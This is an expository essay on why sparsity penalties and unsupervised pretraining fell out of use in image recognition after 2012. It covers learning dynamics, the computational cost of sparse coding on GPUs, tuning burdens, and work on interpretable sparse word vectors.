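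Adding pretraining to AlexNet would have been a fair test of it. Cases and colleagues observed in 2017 that researchers had mostly not systematically compared random and pretrained starts, even where they thought pretraining might help, and gave AlexNet as an example. They attributed this to the amount of work a proper comparison takes, since each kind of start needs its own search for good training settings. Their own study took more than 2,000 runs, on a task far smaller than ImageNet.

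### Pretraining as a head start

In 2013 the value of pretraining was still unsettled. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) reviewed experiments that combined pretraining with newer training methods, including carefully scaled random weights and optimisers that use the curvature of the loss. Pretrained networks still learned faster in these experiments, and in some cases made fewer errors on new examples. But with enough training, networks that started from well-scaled random weights reached the same training loss, so on this reading the only remaining optimisation benefit of pretraining was faster training.

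Saxe and colleagues showed where such a head start could come from by studying linear networks, in which each unit simply outputs its weighted sum. A deep linear network can compute nothing that a single layer can't, but it learns in a way that resembles ordinary deep networks. Let s be the true strength of one association between a pattern in the input and an output, and let u be the strength the network has learned so far. With one hidden layer and suitable starting weights, u changes as

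τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. The strength u is a product of weights from successive layers, so when both are tiny, each has little effect on the output and receives only a small gradient. Learning therefore starts very slowly. Solving the equation gives the time to get from u₀ to u₁:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

With s = 1, reaching a final strength of 0.9 takes about 4.6τ from a start of 0.001 and about 1.1τ from a start of 0.5, so the weak start is roughly four times slower. Depth widens this gap greatly. In the limit of infinitely many layers, with the best learning rate for that depth, the weak start is more than 300 times slower by the corresponding formula. Pretraining gives a network a strong start because an autoencoder has to carry its input through every layer, which leaves u near 1.

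Unsupervised pretraining speeds up learning in deep linear networks only if the patterns along which the inputs vary most are also the ones that matter for the labels. Saxe and colleagues found that this was approximately true of MNIST, and that a pretrained five-layer linear network learned faster on it, even counting the time spent on pretraining. The condition may hold less well for photographs, where a lot of the variation comes from lighting and background, but they did not test that.

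They also got the same head start without any unlabelled data. If each layer's starting weights form a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching it, signals pass through many layers at full strength. Deep linear networks initialised this way learned MNIST exactly as fast as pretrained ones. The theory does not fully carry over to networks with ReLUs, but it suggests that researchers could get much of pretraining's optimisation benefit by choosing random weights more carefully. The difference was modest anyway at about six layers, the typical depth in large applications at the time.

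Faster hardware further reduced the value of pretraining. In a review, Bengio and colleagues reported that pretraining brought little or no improvement when a network had many labels, good starting weights and the right non-linear functions, and was trained long enough. GPUs allowed researchers to train a network on more than 100 million examples, counting repeats. Pretraining had looked essential only three years earlier, when *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* came out, and Bengio and colleagues asked why nobody had discovered this sooner.

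Saxe and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the value of pretraining in combination with momentum (carrying over part of the previous step), convolution, dropout and large labelled datasets "remains unclear", because the most successful supervised experiments had not tried it. A year later, the CIFAR-10 study by Paine's group tested pretraining with momentum, convolution and dropout, but with at most 50,000 labels.

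### An unsupervised objective on ImageNet

A partial test with large labelled data came in 2016. Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, took a fully trained 16-layer VGG network and attached a decoder that rebuilt the image from its upper convolutional layers. They then continued training on both tasks at once:

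loss = classification loss + λ · reconstruction error

In the best version, the reconstruction error covered the image and the activations of several layers. This version reduced top-1 error on ImageNet's validation images from 29.05% to 27.39%, and top-5 error from 10.07% to 9.06%. Further training without the decoder made no significant difference, so the gain did not come merely from longer training.

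The new objective used no additional images, yet it improved a network that already had ReLUs, dropout and 1.2 million labels. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unsupervised learning has nothing to contribute when labels are abundant. The objective also lowered the error on training images from 17.43% to 15.67%, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that it had mainly helped the network find a better solution, which is consistent with the optimisation account.

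However, this was joint training, so both losses acted on the weights until the end. In ordinary pretraining, the unsupervised objective stops before fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning on labels may undo its effects. The reconstruction loss also had no sparsity term. The AlexNet paper was probably right that unlabelled learning could still help a large supervised network, but by 2016 the improvement was small compared with the gains from better architectures.

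### What the supply of labels explains

Researchers dropped unsupervised pretraining largely because labelled data became more plentiful. LeCun (2010) had presented unsupervised learning as a way to train convolutional networks with very few labelled samples, which was much less needed on ImageNet. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) noted that purely supervised training succeeded most clearly where labels were plentiful, as in speech and object recognition. In the experiments on NORB and CIFAR-10, pretraining improved accuracy by several points when few images were labelled, but made almost no difference when all of them were.

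The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining still helped tanh networks with hundreds of thousands of labels and Le's network with millions. ReLUs, good starting weights, shared filters and GPUs all helped networks learn more from the same labels. By 2012 a researcher with a large labelled dataset could combine all of these, and the best image classifiers no longer needed unsupervised pretraining, the stage that used sparsity penalties.

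Whether those penalties had made pretraining any better is a separate question. The main comparisons treated the sparsity term as follows:

| Comparison | Sparsity term in the pretrained network | Sparsity term in the network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, MNIST | no | no |
| Glorot and colleagues, ReLU networks | yes | yes |
| Paine and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | no | no |
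| Jarrett and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | yes | no |
| Le and colleagues, ImageNet | yes | no |

In the first three rows, the sparsity term is the same on both sides, so any difference in accuracy comes from pretraining. In the last two, one side has both pretraining and the sparsity term, and the other has neither. Pretraining helped in both rows, but it might have helped just as much without the sparsity term, since no row compares pretraining with and without that term alone.

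A direct test on ImageNet would have needed three copies of AlexNet trained on the same labels: one without pretraining, one pretrained with an ordinary autoencoder and one pretrained with a sparse autoencoder. Each supervised run took five to six days on two GPUs, so a well-equipped laboratory could have done this in 2013, though tuning each version separately would have multiplied the time. If both pretrained copies had beaten the first by the same margin, researchers would have had reason to keep pretraining and drop the sparsity penalty. If only the sparse version had beaten it, the field would have lost something useful by abandoning sparse pretraining.

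## What sparse objectives cost in computation and tuning

Training three versions of AlexNet would have taken weeks, so the extra computation and tuning that sparse methods required may help explain their decline. Sparse coding searches for a new code for every input, sparse pretraining adds a stage that needs tuning, and graphics processors save little time when values are zero. An L1 penalty on the activations of a supervised network needs neither the search nor the extra stage, so computation and tuning are a much weaker reason for dropping it.

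### The search for each code

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe a popular way to find sparse codes, iterative soft-thresholding. For the objective ‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, one step is

h ← shrink(h − (1/L) · Wᵀ(Wh − x))

As before, x is the input, W the dictionary and h the code, which starts at zero. Wh − x is the error in the current reconstruction, and multiplying it by Wᵀ shows how each coefficient should change to reduce it. The constant L, calculated from the dictionary, keeps the step from overshooting. The shrink function then moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2L, and any coefficient that would cross zero stops there.

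Even a tiny problem can need dozens of steps. In the earlier example, with input (1, 1), two atoms along the axes and one along the diagonal, the first step with λ = 0.2 and L = 2 gives the code (0.45, 0.45, 0.66), in which all three atoms are active. After that, the diagonal atom gains about 0.01 per step while the other two lose about 0.007 each, and those two reach zero only at step 63. The reconstruction is good almost at once, and the remaining steps make the code sparse.

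A more realistic example is an 8 × 8 colour patch, which has 192 numbers, and a dictionary of 1,000 atoms. An ordinary encoder multiplies the patch by each atom once, which takes 192 × 1,000 = 192,000 multiply-adds. Each soft-thresholding step takes twice as many, 384,000, because it multiplies once by W and once by Wᵀ. Fifty steps take 19.2 million, 100 times as many as the ordinary encoder.

Better algorithms reduce this computation considerably. If the program computes WᵀW in advance and multiplies only by the non-zero coefficients, a code with 50 active atoms needs about 50,000 multiply-adds per step. Fifty steps then take about 2.7 million, including the initial product Wᵀx, or 14 times the single pass. Coordinate descent updates only the coefficient that would change most at each step, which takes about 1,000 multiply-adds. Gregor and LeCun considered it probably the fastest method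 available in 2010.

Slow computation still limited what people could test. Rigamonti and colleagues found matching pursuit too slow to evaluate on the larger Caltech-101 images or to use for learning filters on any dataset. In 2014 Rigamonti and colleagues still described the optimisation as computationally demanding, despite years of work on faster algorithms, and argued that leaving it out would let researchers handle much larger problems.

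### Encoders that predict the code

Researchers had already found a way around most of this expense. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, introduced Predictive Sparse Decomposition, the method behind the learned filters that Jarrett's group later compared with random ones. It adds a third term to the sparse coding objective:

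‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ + α‖h − F(x)‖²

F is an encoder with one layer of tanh units. During training, the program still searches for the best code h, but the last term pulls h and the encoder's prediction, F(x), towards each other. After training, the program skips the search and uses F(x) as the code.

On 9 × 9 patches with 64 atoms, the encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign, an exact sparse coding algorithm. At the sparsity level that gave the best recognition, it was more than 800 times faster. The encoder's predictions only roughly approximated the exact codes, but they gave at least as good accuracy on Caltech-101.

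Gregor and LeCun wanted closer approximations. A one-layer encoder has no way to let one atom suppress another, so two similar edge filters both respond to the same edge. They rewrote the soft-thresholding step as

h ← shrink(Vx + Mh)

where M lets active atoms inhibit one another. In the ordinary algorithm, the dictionary determines both V and M. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of steps in advance and trained V, M and the thresholds so that the output came as close as possible to the exact code.

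FISTA, an accelerated form of soft-thresholding, needed 18 steps with 100 atoms and 35 steps with 400 atoms to match the accuracy of one learned step. The learned version needs fewer steps because it only has to work on the kind of images it was trained on, whereas FISTA works for any input.

They also made a learned version of coordinate descent and tested it on MNIST. They split each digit into 25 overlapping patches, coded each patch with 256 coefficients, and fed the codes to a simple classifier.

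| Encoding method | Relative time | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with learned filters and thresholds | 1 | 1.66% |
| Coordinate descent, stopped after 10 updates | 2.1 | 1.58% |
| Learned coordinate descent, 10 updates | 2.1 | 1.42% |
| Coordinate descent, run to the end | 37 | 1.33% |

Gregor and LeCun treated differences below 0.1 points as insignificant, so the learned encoder essentially matched the full search in about a seventeenth of the time. The crudest encoder lost only a third of a point. When they coded each whole digit at once with 784 coefficients, the full search took only 4.6 times as long as a single pass, so the extra time needed for exact codes depended heavily on the set-up.

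With these encoders, the search was needed only during training. Gregor and LeCun had to find the exact code for each training patch before the encoder could learn to predict it. If α in the 2008 objective is very large, the code has to equal the prediction, and the method becomes similar to a sparse autoencoder, which needs no search. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported that this version was very fast and worked well when the code was about as large as the input. Keeping the search during training gave better features when there were many more coefficients than inputs.

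By 2010, slow encoding was no longer a good reason to reject sparse codes for recognition, but learned encoders had also made sparse coding less distinctive. If a learned encoder takes no inhibition steps and its codes can't be negative, each coefficient is max(0, v·x − θ), where v is a learned filter and θ is a threshold. This is a ReLU with a bias of −θ. Gregor and LeCun pointed out that their encoders could form part of a larger system trained as a whole, and anyone with enough labels could train such a layer on them directly, without computing a sparse code.

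### Tuning an extra stage

Sparse autoencoders did not have to search for a code for each input, but they still needed tuning when used for pretraining. Bengio (2012) wrote in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* that unsupervised pretraining helped in most settings and very rarely hurt, but required more training time and more hyperparameters (values chosen before training).

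Each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of combinations in a grid search. In Bengio's example, five hyperparameters with six values each make 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A KL sparsity penalty adds two more hyperparameters, the target activation and the weight of the penalty, which raise the total to 279,936 if each also has six values. Bengio recommended trying random combinations instead, which works far better than a full grid when only a few of the hyperparameters matter much.

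A sparsity weight is also awkward to tune separately from the number of units and the amount of weight decay. All three limit how much the network can memorise, so the best value of each depends on the others. Bengio noted that more hidden units can generally compensate for greater sparsity.

In Bengio's experience, unsupervised pretraining raised the best layer size from hundreds of units to thousands, probably because many units learned features of the input that were irrelevant to the labels. In a fully connected network, making every layer ten times as wide requires roughly 100 times as many multiply-adds. The wider layers may have added more computation than the sparsity penalty did, and pretrained networks needed them with or without a penalty.

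Researchers could tune a pretrained network with less computation by choosing the settings one layer at a time. They trained the first layer with several settings, put a simple classifier on top of each version, kept the best version and moved on to the next layer. With three layers and 20 settings for each, this would take 60 layer-training runs, while testing every combination would mean comparing 8,000 networks. But the layer that worked best under a simple classifier might not work best after fine-tuning.

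When unsupervised pretraining is a separate first stage, researchers usually can't predict performance in the second stage from results in the first, so they wait a long time to learn whether a change to pretraining helped. Goodfellow, Bengio and colleagues list this delay in their textbook as a disadvantage of training in two stages. Two-stage training also has no single setting for adjusting pretraining's influence. When a network trains on both objectives at once, researchers can reliably weaken the unsupervised objective's influence by lowering one coefficient.

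Training AlexNet on ImageNet took Krizhevsky and colleagues five to six days on two GPUs. At that rate, fine-tuning it from ten different versions of an unsupervised stage would have taken seven to nine weeks, not counting the pretraining. They said they omitted pretraining for simplicity, which is consistent with wanting to avoid this kind of delay.

Researchers could also make better use of the time that sparse objectives took by training larger networks on more data. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the size of their network was limited mainly by GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate, and that all their experiments suggested larger datasets and faster GPUs would improve the results.

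### Zeros on graphics processors

Sparse activations might have been worth the extra computation and tuning if the zeros had made networks faster. A zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so a layer whose inputs are 80% zeros needs only a fifth of its multiplications.

To skip the zeros in a sparse input, a program has to find the non-zero inputs and fetch their weights, which interrupts the regular pattern that processors handle best. Bengio estimated that this makes each multiply-add take about twice as long or more. If it takes twice as long, a layer with half its inputs at zero, as in a newly initialized ReLU network, saves no time. With 80% zeros, the layer runs at most 2.5 times faster.

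GPUs make the problem worse because they get their speed by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Bengio reported that GPUs routinely trained large networks 4 to 40 times faster than ordinary processors. To use a GPU's full capacity, programs process images in batches, and every image in a batch has its zeros in different places. The program can skip a unit's outgoing weights entirely only if that unit is off for the whole batch. If each unit is off for 80% of images, independently across images, the chance that a given unit is off for an entire AlexNet batch of 128 is 0.8¹²⁸, or less than one in a trillion. Real activations aren't independent, and a few units may be off nearly all the time, but by this estimate scattered zeros save almost no computation. They save more when a network processes one input at a time, because the program can then skip the outgoing weights of every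 unit that is off.

Gregor and LeCun's timings show a related effect on ordinary processors. Their single-pass encoder ran five times faster when it handled patches in batches, but coordinate descent could not use batching because it has to pick a different coefficient for each patch. The full search took 37 times as long as the batched encoder, and would have taken only about eight times as long as the encoder without batching. Better hardware and software for dense arithmetic therefore widened the gap between plain filtering and sparse coding.

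In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) had trouble computing efficiently with sparse weights when they built a GPU version of the large sparse autoencoder that Le's group had trained on YouTube frames. Each unit in that network connects only to a small window of the image, so most entries in its weight matrix are zero. General-purpose code for sparse matrices was much slower than code for dense ones, and the first attempt by Coates's group to write their own reached about 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion.

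Coates and colleagues solved this by rearranging the network so that groups of units shared exactly the same window, which let the program cut the sparse matrix into small dense blocks. The main multiplication then ran at 885 billion operations per second, against 1,080 billion for an ordinary dense one. This worked because they could choose the positions of the zeros in advance. An L1 penalty on activations produces zeros in different positions for each input, so the same rearrangement isn't possible.

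### The large runs of 2012 and 2013

Le's network is the best-known example of sparse pretraining at great expense.

| Training run | Parameters | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 2 consumer GPUs | 5 to 6 days |
| Le and colleagues' sparse autoencoder (2012) | 1 billion | 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores | 3 days |
| Coates and colleagues' sparse autoencoder (2013) | 1 billion | 3 machines with 12 GPUs | about 2 days |
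| Coates and colleagues' largest network (2013) | 11 billion | 16 machines with 64 GPUs | 3 days |

In 2012, anyone with a good desktop computer could repeat AlexNet, but Coates and colleagues judged that most deep learning researchers probably lacked the resources used for Le's network. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's hardware at about $1 million and the GPU system's at about $20,000.

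A year later the difference had nearly disappeared. Twelve GPUs for two days is about 24 GPU-days, roughly twice what AlexNet used, for a network with about 17 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the GPUs were newer and the tasks were different, but it suggests that much of the original expense came from using CPUs. If money had been the main obstacle to large-scale sparse pretraining, we would expect to see a revival around 2013.

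The sparsity term added almost no computation to the network built by Le and colleagues. Each pooling unit outputs the square root of a sum of squared filter responses, and the sparsity term adds up essentially those same numbers. Most of the computation was in the filters. Each one covered an 18 × 18 window in three colours, or 972 weights, and weights were not shared between positions.

Le and colleagues thought that limited computing time had held back unsupervised learning more generally. They suggested that researchers had shrunk their images and networks to finish training in a reasonable time, and that this was partly why earlier methods had learned little beyond edges and blobs. But supervised networks faced the same limit before GPUs, so it helps explain the slow progress before 2012 more than why supervised learning then replaced unsupervised learning.

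### Which losses cost can explain

The amount of computation required explains the decline of per-input optimisation fairly well. The search was slow and poorly suited to GPUs, and on clean images it was no more accurate than plain convolution. Learned encoders removed most of the computation at recognition time, but they did so by turning sparse coding into something very like an ordinary network layer.

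The added computation and tuning also help explain why the unsupervised stage disappeared from image recognition. That stage required more settings to tune, larger layers and slow feedback, while its benefit was shrinking as labels became plentiful. These drawbacks don't depend on a sparsity term, so pretraining with denoising autoencoders had much the same ones.

The penalty itself takes too little computation to explain the decline. One of AlexNet's layers has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units. For each training image, its forward pass takes about 16.8 million multiply-adds and its backward pass about twice that, for a total of roughly 50 million. An L1 penalty on the layer's ReLU activations takes 4,096 additions to compute and another 4,096 to include in the gradient, which is about 1/6,000 of that total. Even the KL penalty can be computed without the second forward pass that Ng described.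 Bengio mentions researchers who averaged each unit's activation over the current batch instead of the whole dataset.

Tuning the penalty's weight would still have taken some work, which matters when each run lasts nearly a week. But Krizhevsky and colleagues accepted more work than that from dropout and local response normalisation, because both reduced errors on new images. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed, and normalisation had four constants, which they chose by testing on validation images. A sparsity penalty would have added far less computation than dropout and been simpler to tune than normalisation, so a similar improvement in accuracy would easily have justified it.

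## What researchers said sparsity was for, and why they dropped it

Since the computation they require doesn't explain why sparsity penalties disappeared from supervised networks, the reason may lie in what researchers wanted from sparsity. If they had wanted sparse activations to make networks understandable, they would have had a reason to keep the penalty even when it didn't improve accuracy. But in their papers they mostly gave other reasons, many of which no longer applied once networks learned from labels.

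### The aims in the papers

Between 1996 and 2013, some of the main works on sparse learning gave these purposes for it:

| Work | What sparsity was for |
|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field (1996) | explaining how cells in the visual cortex respond to images |
| Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2008) | quickly computed features for recognising objects |
| Bengio (2009) | codes whose parts the next stage of a system can easily use |
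| Zeiler's deconvolutional network (2010) | keeping unsupervised learning away from trivial solutions |
| Ng (2011) | learning features from unlabelled data without copying the input |
| *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) | disentangling, variable-size codes, linear separability, likeness to neurons |
| Le and colleagues (2011) | learning high-level features from unlabelled images |
| Bengio and colleagues (2012) | reflecting the assumption that few factors matter for any one input |
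| *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) | pretraining networks for classification |

The entry for Zeiler's network follows Paine and colleagues, who describe the networks of Jarrett's group in the same way.

None of these purposes is to help a person understand the trained network. Bengio came closest in 2009, when he argued for easily interpreted codes. Olshausen and Field wanted to understand the brain rather than the network.

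The idea that sparse codes are readable was around before 2012, but the best-known neural network papers didn't argue for sparsity on those grounds. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) says that researchers in other fields had used such codes to increase "separability and interpretability", and cites a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field. It also points to non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that builds data only by adding parts, which researchers had used for interpretable codes since 1999.

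The fullest list of reasons is in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. One was biological. Studies of the brain's energy use suggest that only 1% to 4% of neurons are active at once, whereas the units of a new sigmoid network all start at about half strength. The other reasons were computational:

- **Disentangling.** In a dense code, almost any change in the input alters most of the activations. In a code that is sparse and robust to small changes, roughly the same units stay active.
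- **Variable size.** Some inputs contain more information than others, and a sparse network can use more units for those.
- **Linear separability.** Spreading the information over many dimensions makes it more likely that a simple classifier can separate the categories.
- **Richness.** A sparse code can still distinguish far more inputs than a code that assigns each input to a single cluster.

The last point depends on a counting argument. With 1,000 clusters, a system can distinguish 1,000 kinds of input. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a code with k active units can distinguish up to about 2ᵏ, so 20 active units are enough for about a million. A dense code with 1,000 units could in principle distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Glorot and colleagues therefore presented sparsity as a compromise: sparse codes can distinguish fewer inputs than dense ones, but they are easier to separate.

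A classifier's error is a fair test of most of these computational reasons. If sparsity makes categories easier to separate, error should fall when a penalty makes the activations sparser. But in the same paper, error stayed flat across a wide range of sparsity, so a researcher who accepted the separability argument had little reason to keep the penalty.

Other aims came to matter less for different reasons. A supervised network outputs a label, so it needs no penalty to stop it copying its input. Even autoencoders had alternatives to sparsity by then, and Paine and colleagues list adding noise to the input and penalising large derivatives. Learning from unlabelled images mattered less once a million labelled ones were available. Similarity to the brain didn't count in a contest judged on error rates, though it may still have appealed to researchers interested in neuroscience.

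By 2012, the stated aim of sparsity no longer required a penalty on activations. Bengio and colleagues wrote that features could reflect the small number of relevant factors by often being zero or by being insensitive to small changes in the input. They listed several ways to achieve this, including using a function that is often flat at zero, as the ReLU is.

### Disentangling and interpretability

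Disentangling overlaps with interpretability. In their textbook *Deep Learning*, Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal representation as one in which separate features, or separate directions in feature space, correspond to separate causes of the data. For a photograph of a car, the causes might include the car's model, the camera angle and the lighting. A person might find such features easy to interpret.

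But the textbook gives a different reason for separating the causes. If the label is one of the main causes, a system that has separated them can predict the label easily. The textbook calls a representation good when it makes a later learning task easier, and the 2012 review by Bengio and colleagues similarly says that a good representation is useful as input to a supervised predictor. Neither criterion involves a person looking at the features.

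Glorot's version of disentangling is even weaker, requiring only that small changes in the input leave roughly the same units active. A unit that responds both to trucks seen from the left and to frogs in the shade can fit this definition. It is rarely active, its response may be stable, and a classifier can use other units to tell the trucks from the frogs. But someone looking at the images that activate it would struggle to say what it represents.

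Readable features can also be dense. For example, three numbers that give a ball's height, size and brightness are easy to understand, and all three are non-zero in nearly every picture. The textbook also distinguishes sparsity from disentangling. It treats sparse codes as an example of representations that are easy to model, and warns that a representation that cleanly separates the causes of the data may not be easy to model.

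### Looking at filters

Researchers did examine what their networks had learned, mostly in the first layer. A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel it covers, so it can be displayed as a small picture. Paine and colleagues wrote that inspecting these pictures was one way to "ensure the quality" of what their autoencoder had learned. They also trained an extra autoencoder with 7 × 7 filters instead of 5 × 5 to compare its filters directly with those of an earlier group. They saw "interpretable patterns", mainly oriented edges and spots with contrasting surroundings. The rest of the paper is about accuracy.

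Networks trained without a sparsity penalty still learned edge filters, so researchers who looked at filters only to check that training had worked could drop the penalty.

Srivastava and colleagues relied more heavily on the pictures. Their autoencoders with and without dropout rebuilt test images about equally well, but in the pictures, only the units trained with dropout seemed to detect recognisable features. The researchers took this as evidence that dropout stops units from depending on one another, which they thought was probably the main reason it reduces errors on new images. They wanted to understand what the units had learned in order to explain an improvement in accuracy.

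Experiments with restricted Boltzmann machines suggest that sparser activations don't necessarily produce clearer filters. Dropout made these networks' activations much sparser without a sparsity penalty, but their filters looked coarser than the sharply defined strokes learned by the ordinary version.

Talks also presented pictures first and scores afterwards. In a set of slides, Ng (2013) showed a sparse network trained on faces, whose successive layers represented edges, parts of faces and whole faces. He compared the lower layers of such networks with areas V1 and V2 of the visual cortex. He then gave accuracies to show how well feature learning worked, including 82.0% on CIFAR for Stanford's method against 80.5% for the best earlier result. Paine and colleagues list the same 82.0% for a network by Coates and Ng that learned its filters with k-means, a clustering method. If this is the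 same result, the pictures and the score came from different systems.

### Word vectors with readable dimensions

Some researchers who worked on language did want representations that people could interpret, and they kept explicit sparsity. They started from word vectors. Each word has a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The best-known methods, word2vec and GloVe, produce dense vectors, in which a single position, called a dimension, rarely means anything by itself.

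*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example using the word "mathematics". In one of the GloVe dimensions where "mathematics had its largest values, the other words with large values included "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". After the vectors were made sparse, the words in a dimension for "mathematics" included "mathematical, equations, theory, quantum".

Their argument for sparsity came from psychology. People describe a thing by naming a few of its typical properties and leaving out the countless ones it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not that it has no Statue of Liberty. A readable vector should therefore have few non-zero entries and no negative ones.

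In 2012, the year of AlexNet, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell named interpretability as an aim in the title of their paper, *Learning effective and interpretable semantic models using nonnegative sparse embedding*. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, the method factorises a table of how often words occur together into sparse, non-negative vectors. So at least one group was using explicit sparsity for interpretability while image researchers were abandoning it.

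Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to vectors that other methods had already learned:

minimise over D and A: ‖X − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

X holds the dense vectors, D is the dictionary, and A holds the new sparse vectors. The last term limits the size of the dictionary's entries. The method turned GloVe vectors with 300 entries into vectors with 3,000 entries, of which 91% were zero.

They measured readability with a word intrusion test. A judge sees five words, four of which have the highest values on one dimension. The fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top tenth on some other. If the dimension has a clear meaning, the intruder should stand out, as "identity" does among "naval, industrial, technological, marine". Random guessing would find it 20% of the time. Three judges answered 100 questions about each type of vector, and their accuracy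 averaged 57% for the dense vectors and 71% for the sparse ones.

Accuracy also improved, with the average score across seven language tasks and four kinds of starting vector rising from 71.0 to 75.2. The zeros may not have caused the gain, since the sparse vectors were also ten to twenty times longer. Two simpler methods that set entries to zero without lengthening the vectors lowered the average to 69.0 and 69.8, although they also discarded most of the information about each entry's size.

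Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units instead. Each activation z was limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the loss, with the settings they chose, was

reconstruction error + Σ max(0, ρ̂ − 0.15)² + average over words of Σ z(1 − z)

Both sums run over the hidden units. The middle term penalises a unit whose average activation ρ̂ is above 0.15. A unit could satisfy that term by being slightly active for every word, which would give a reader very little information. The last term discourages this, because z(1 − z) is zero when an activation is exactly 0 or 1 and largest at one half. At a similar reconstruction error, adding the last term made the GloVe version 22% sparser and the word2vec version 67% sparser.

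They also tried an L1 penalty, which gave less coherent dimensions at the same reconstruction error, so the form of sparsity mattered for readability. They suggest L1 did worse partly because it only adds up activations. It gives the same score to a code in which one unit is off for every word and a code in which two units are each off for half the words, though the second is much more informative.

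The first two rows of the table come from intrusion tests on up to 300 dimensions of each kind of vector, with three workers per question. The other rows are scores on four of the seven language tasks.

| | GloVe | Faruqui's method on GloVe | SPINE on GloVe | word2vec | Faruqui's method on word2vec | SPINE on word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |
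| All three workers agreed | 22% | 21% | 47% | 18% | 28% | 48% |
| Classifying questions | 82.8% | 89.2% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Classifying computer news | 71.7% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 72.7% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| Bracketing noun phrases | 73.1% | 70.3% | 74.9% | 78.1% | 72.2% | 75.4% |
| Word similarity (correlation × 100) | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

The dense vectors did barely better than guessing. Faruqui's method also did much worse in this test than in Faruqui's own paper, where judges found 71% of intruders. Faruqui and colleagues had tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance for each kind of vector, which may have been the easiest to interpret, while Subramanian and colleagues drew dimensions at random. Subramanian's group also shortened Faruqui's vectors to 1,000 entries to match its own. The size of the sparse vectors' advantage therefore depends heavily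 on the test, but both groups found them easier to interpret than dense ones.

More readable vectors were not always more accurate. SPINE beat the original GloVe vectors on six of the seven tasks, but beat word2vec on only three. Faruqui's vectors built from word2vec were less readable than SPINE's but beat them on five. Subramanian and colleagues also found that using 2,000 or more hidden units made the dimensions still more readable but severely hurt task performance. They chose their settings with an automatic measure of coherence while limiting reconstruction error. Choosing them by task accuracy alone would have produced less readable vectors.

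Later work on word vectors kept both the sparsity penalty and the intruder test. *Word Equations* (2020) told participants which word a dimension stood for. With that hint, participants found the intruder significantly more often in its vectors than in vectors from ordinary sparse coding. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) replaced the human judges with a formula that compares the top words' distances from each other with their distances from the intruder.

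This is good evidence that researchers who valued readable dimensions had a reason to keep explicit sparsity, but it doesn't show that image researchers would have kept it if they had shared that goal. Sparse word vectors took little computation to make because the computationally intensive training was already finished. Faruqui and colleagues hoped that readable features would help people find errors in language systems, where discrete, sparse features were still standard. The hidden layers of image networks had no such tradition. Even Faruqui and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "most importantly" their vectors did better on benchmarks.

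### The researchers' own explanations

Accounts of why pretraining declined are easy to find. FastML's blog post *Deep learning these days* reprints a comment by Sander Dieleman, who had won a galaxy-classification contest. He dates the "pre-training era" from about 2006 to the early 2010s, when people adopted ReLUs and then dropout. In his view, pretraining had helped with overfitting and with gradients that shrank as they passed back through many layers. ReLUs greatly reduced the gradient problem and dropout greatly reduced overfitting, so pretraining was no longer needed except where labels were very scarce and unlabelled data plentiful.

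Dieleman's explanation agrees well with the experiments on pretraining, but he doesn't mention sparsity. He credits ReLUs with making training easier and faster, and he counts maxout, whose activations are dense, as one of their modern variants.

FastML adds a different argument, that unsupervised learning may find structure that is irrelevant to the task. The textbook by Bengio and colleagues gives an example in which a robot's autoencoder learned to rebuild camera images but left out a ping-pong ball that the robot needed to find. The ball covered so few pixels that omitting it hardly raised the reconstruction error. The same robot could handle baseballs, which are larger. A network could learn from labels that the ball matters, but not from a sparsity penalty. The penalty might even make the omission more likely, since representing the ball would add to it.

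The textbook explains why pretraining survived longer for language than for images. Before training, a system represents each word as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every pair of different words is equally far apart and "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "tax". Pretraining teaches the system which words are similar. Pixels already contain some information about which images are alike, so image networks had less to gain. The textbook also notes that supervised training imposes no explicit condition on a network's intermediate features, but this doesn't explain why researchers left out sparsity terms.

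Bengio and Goodfellow, who co-wrote the textbook, had won the transfer-learning contests of 2011 with colleagues by using unsupervised methods. They therefore had an interest in defending pretraining, which makes their judgement that researchers had largely abandoned it more convincing.

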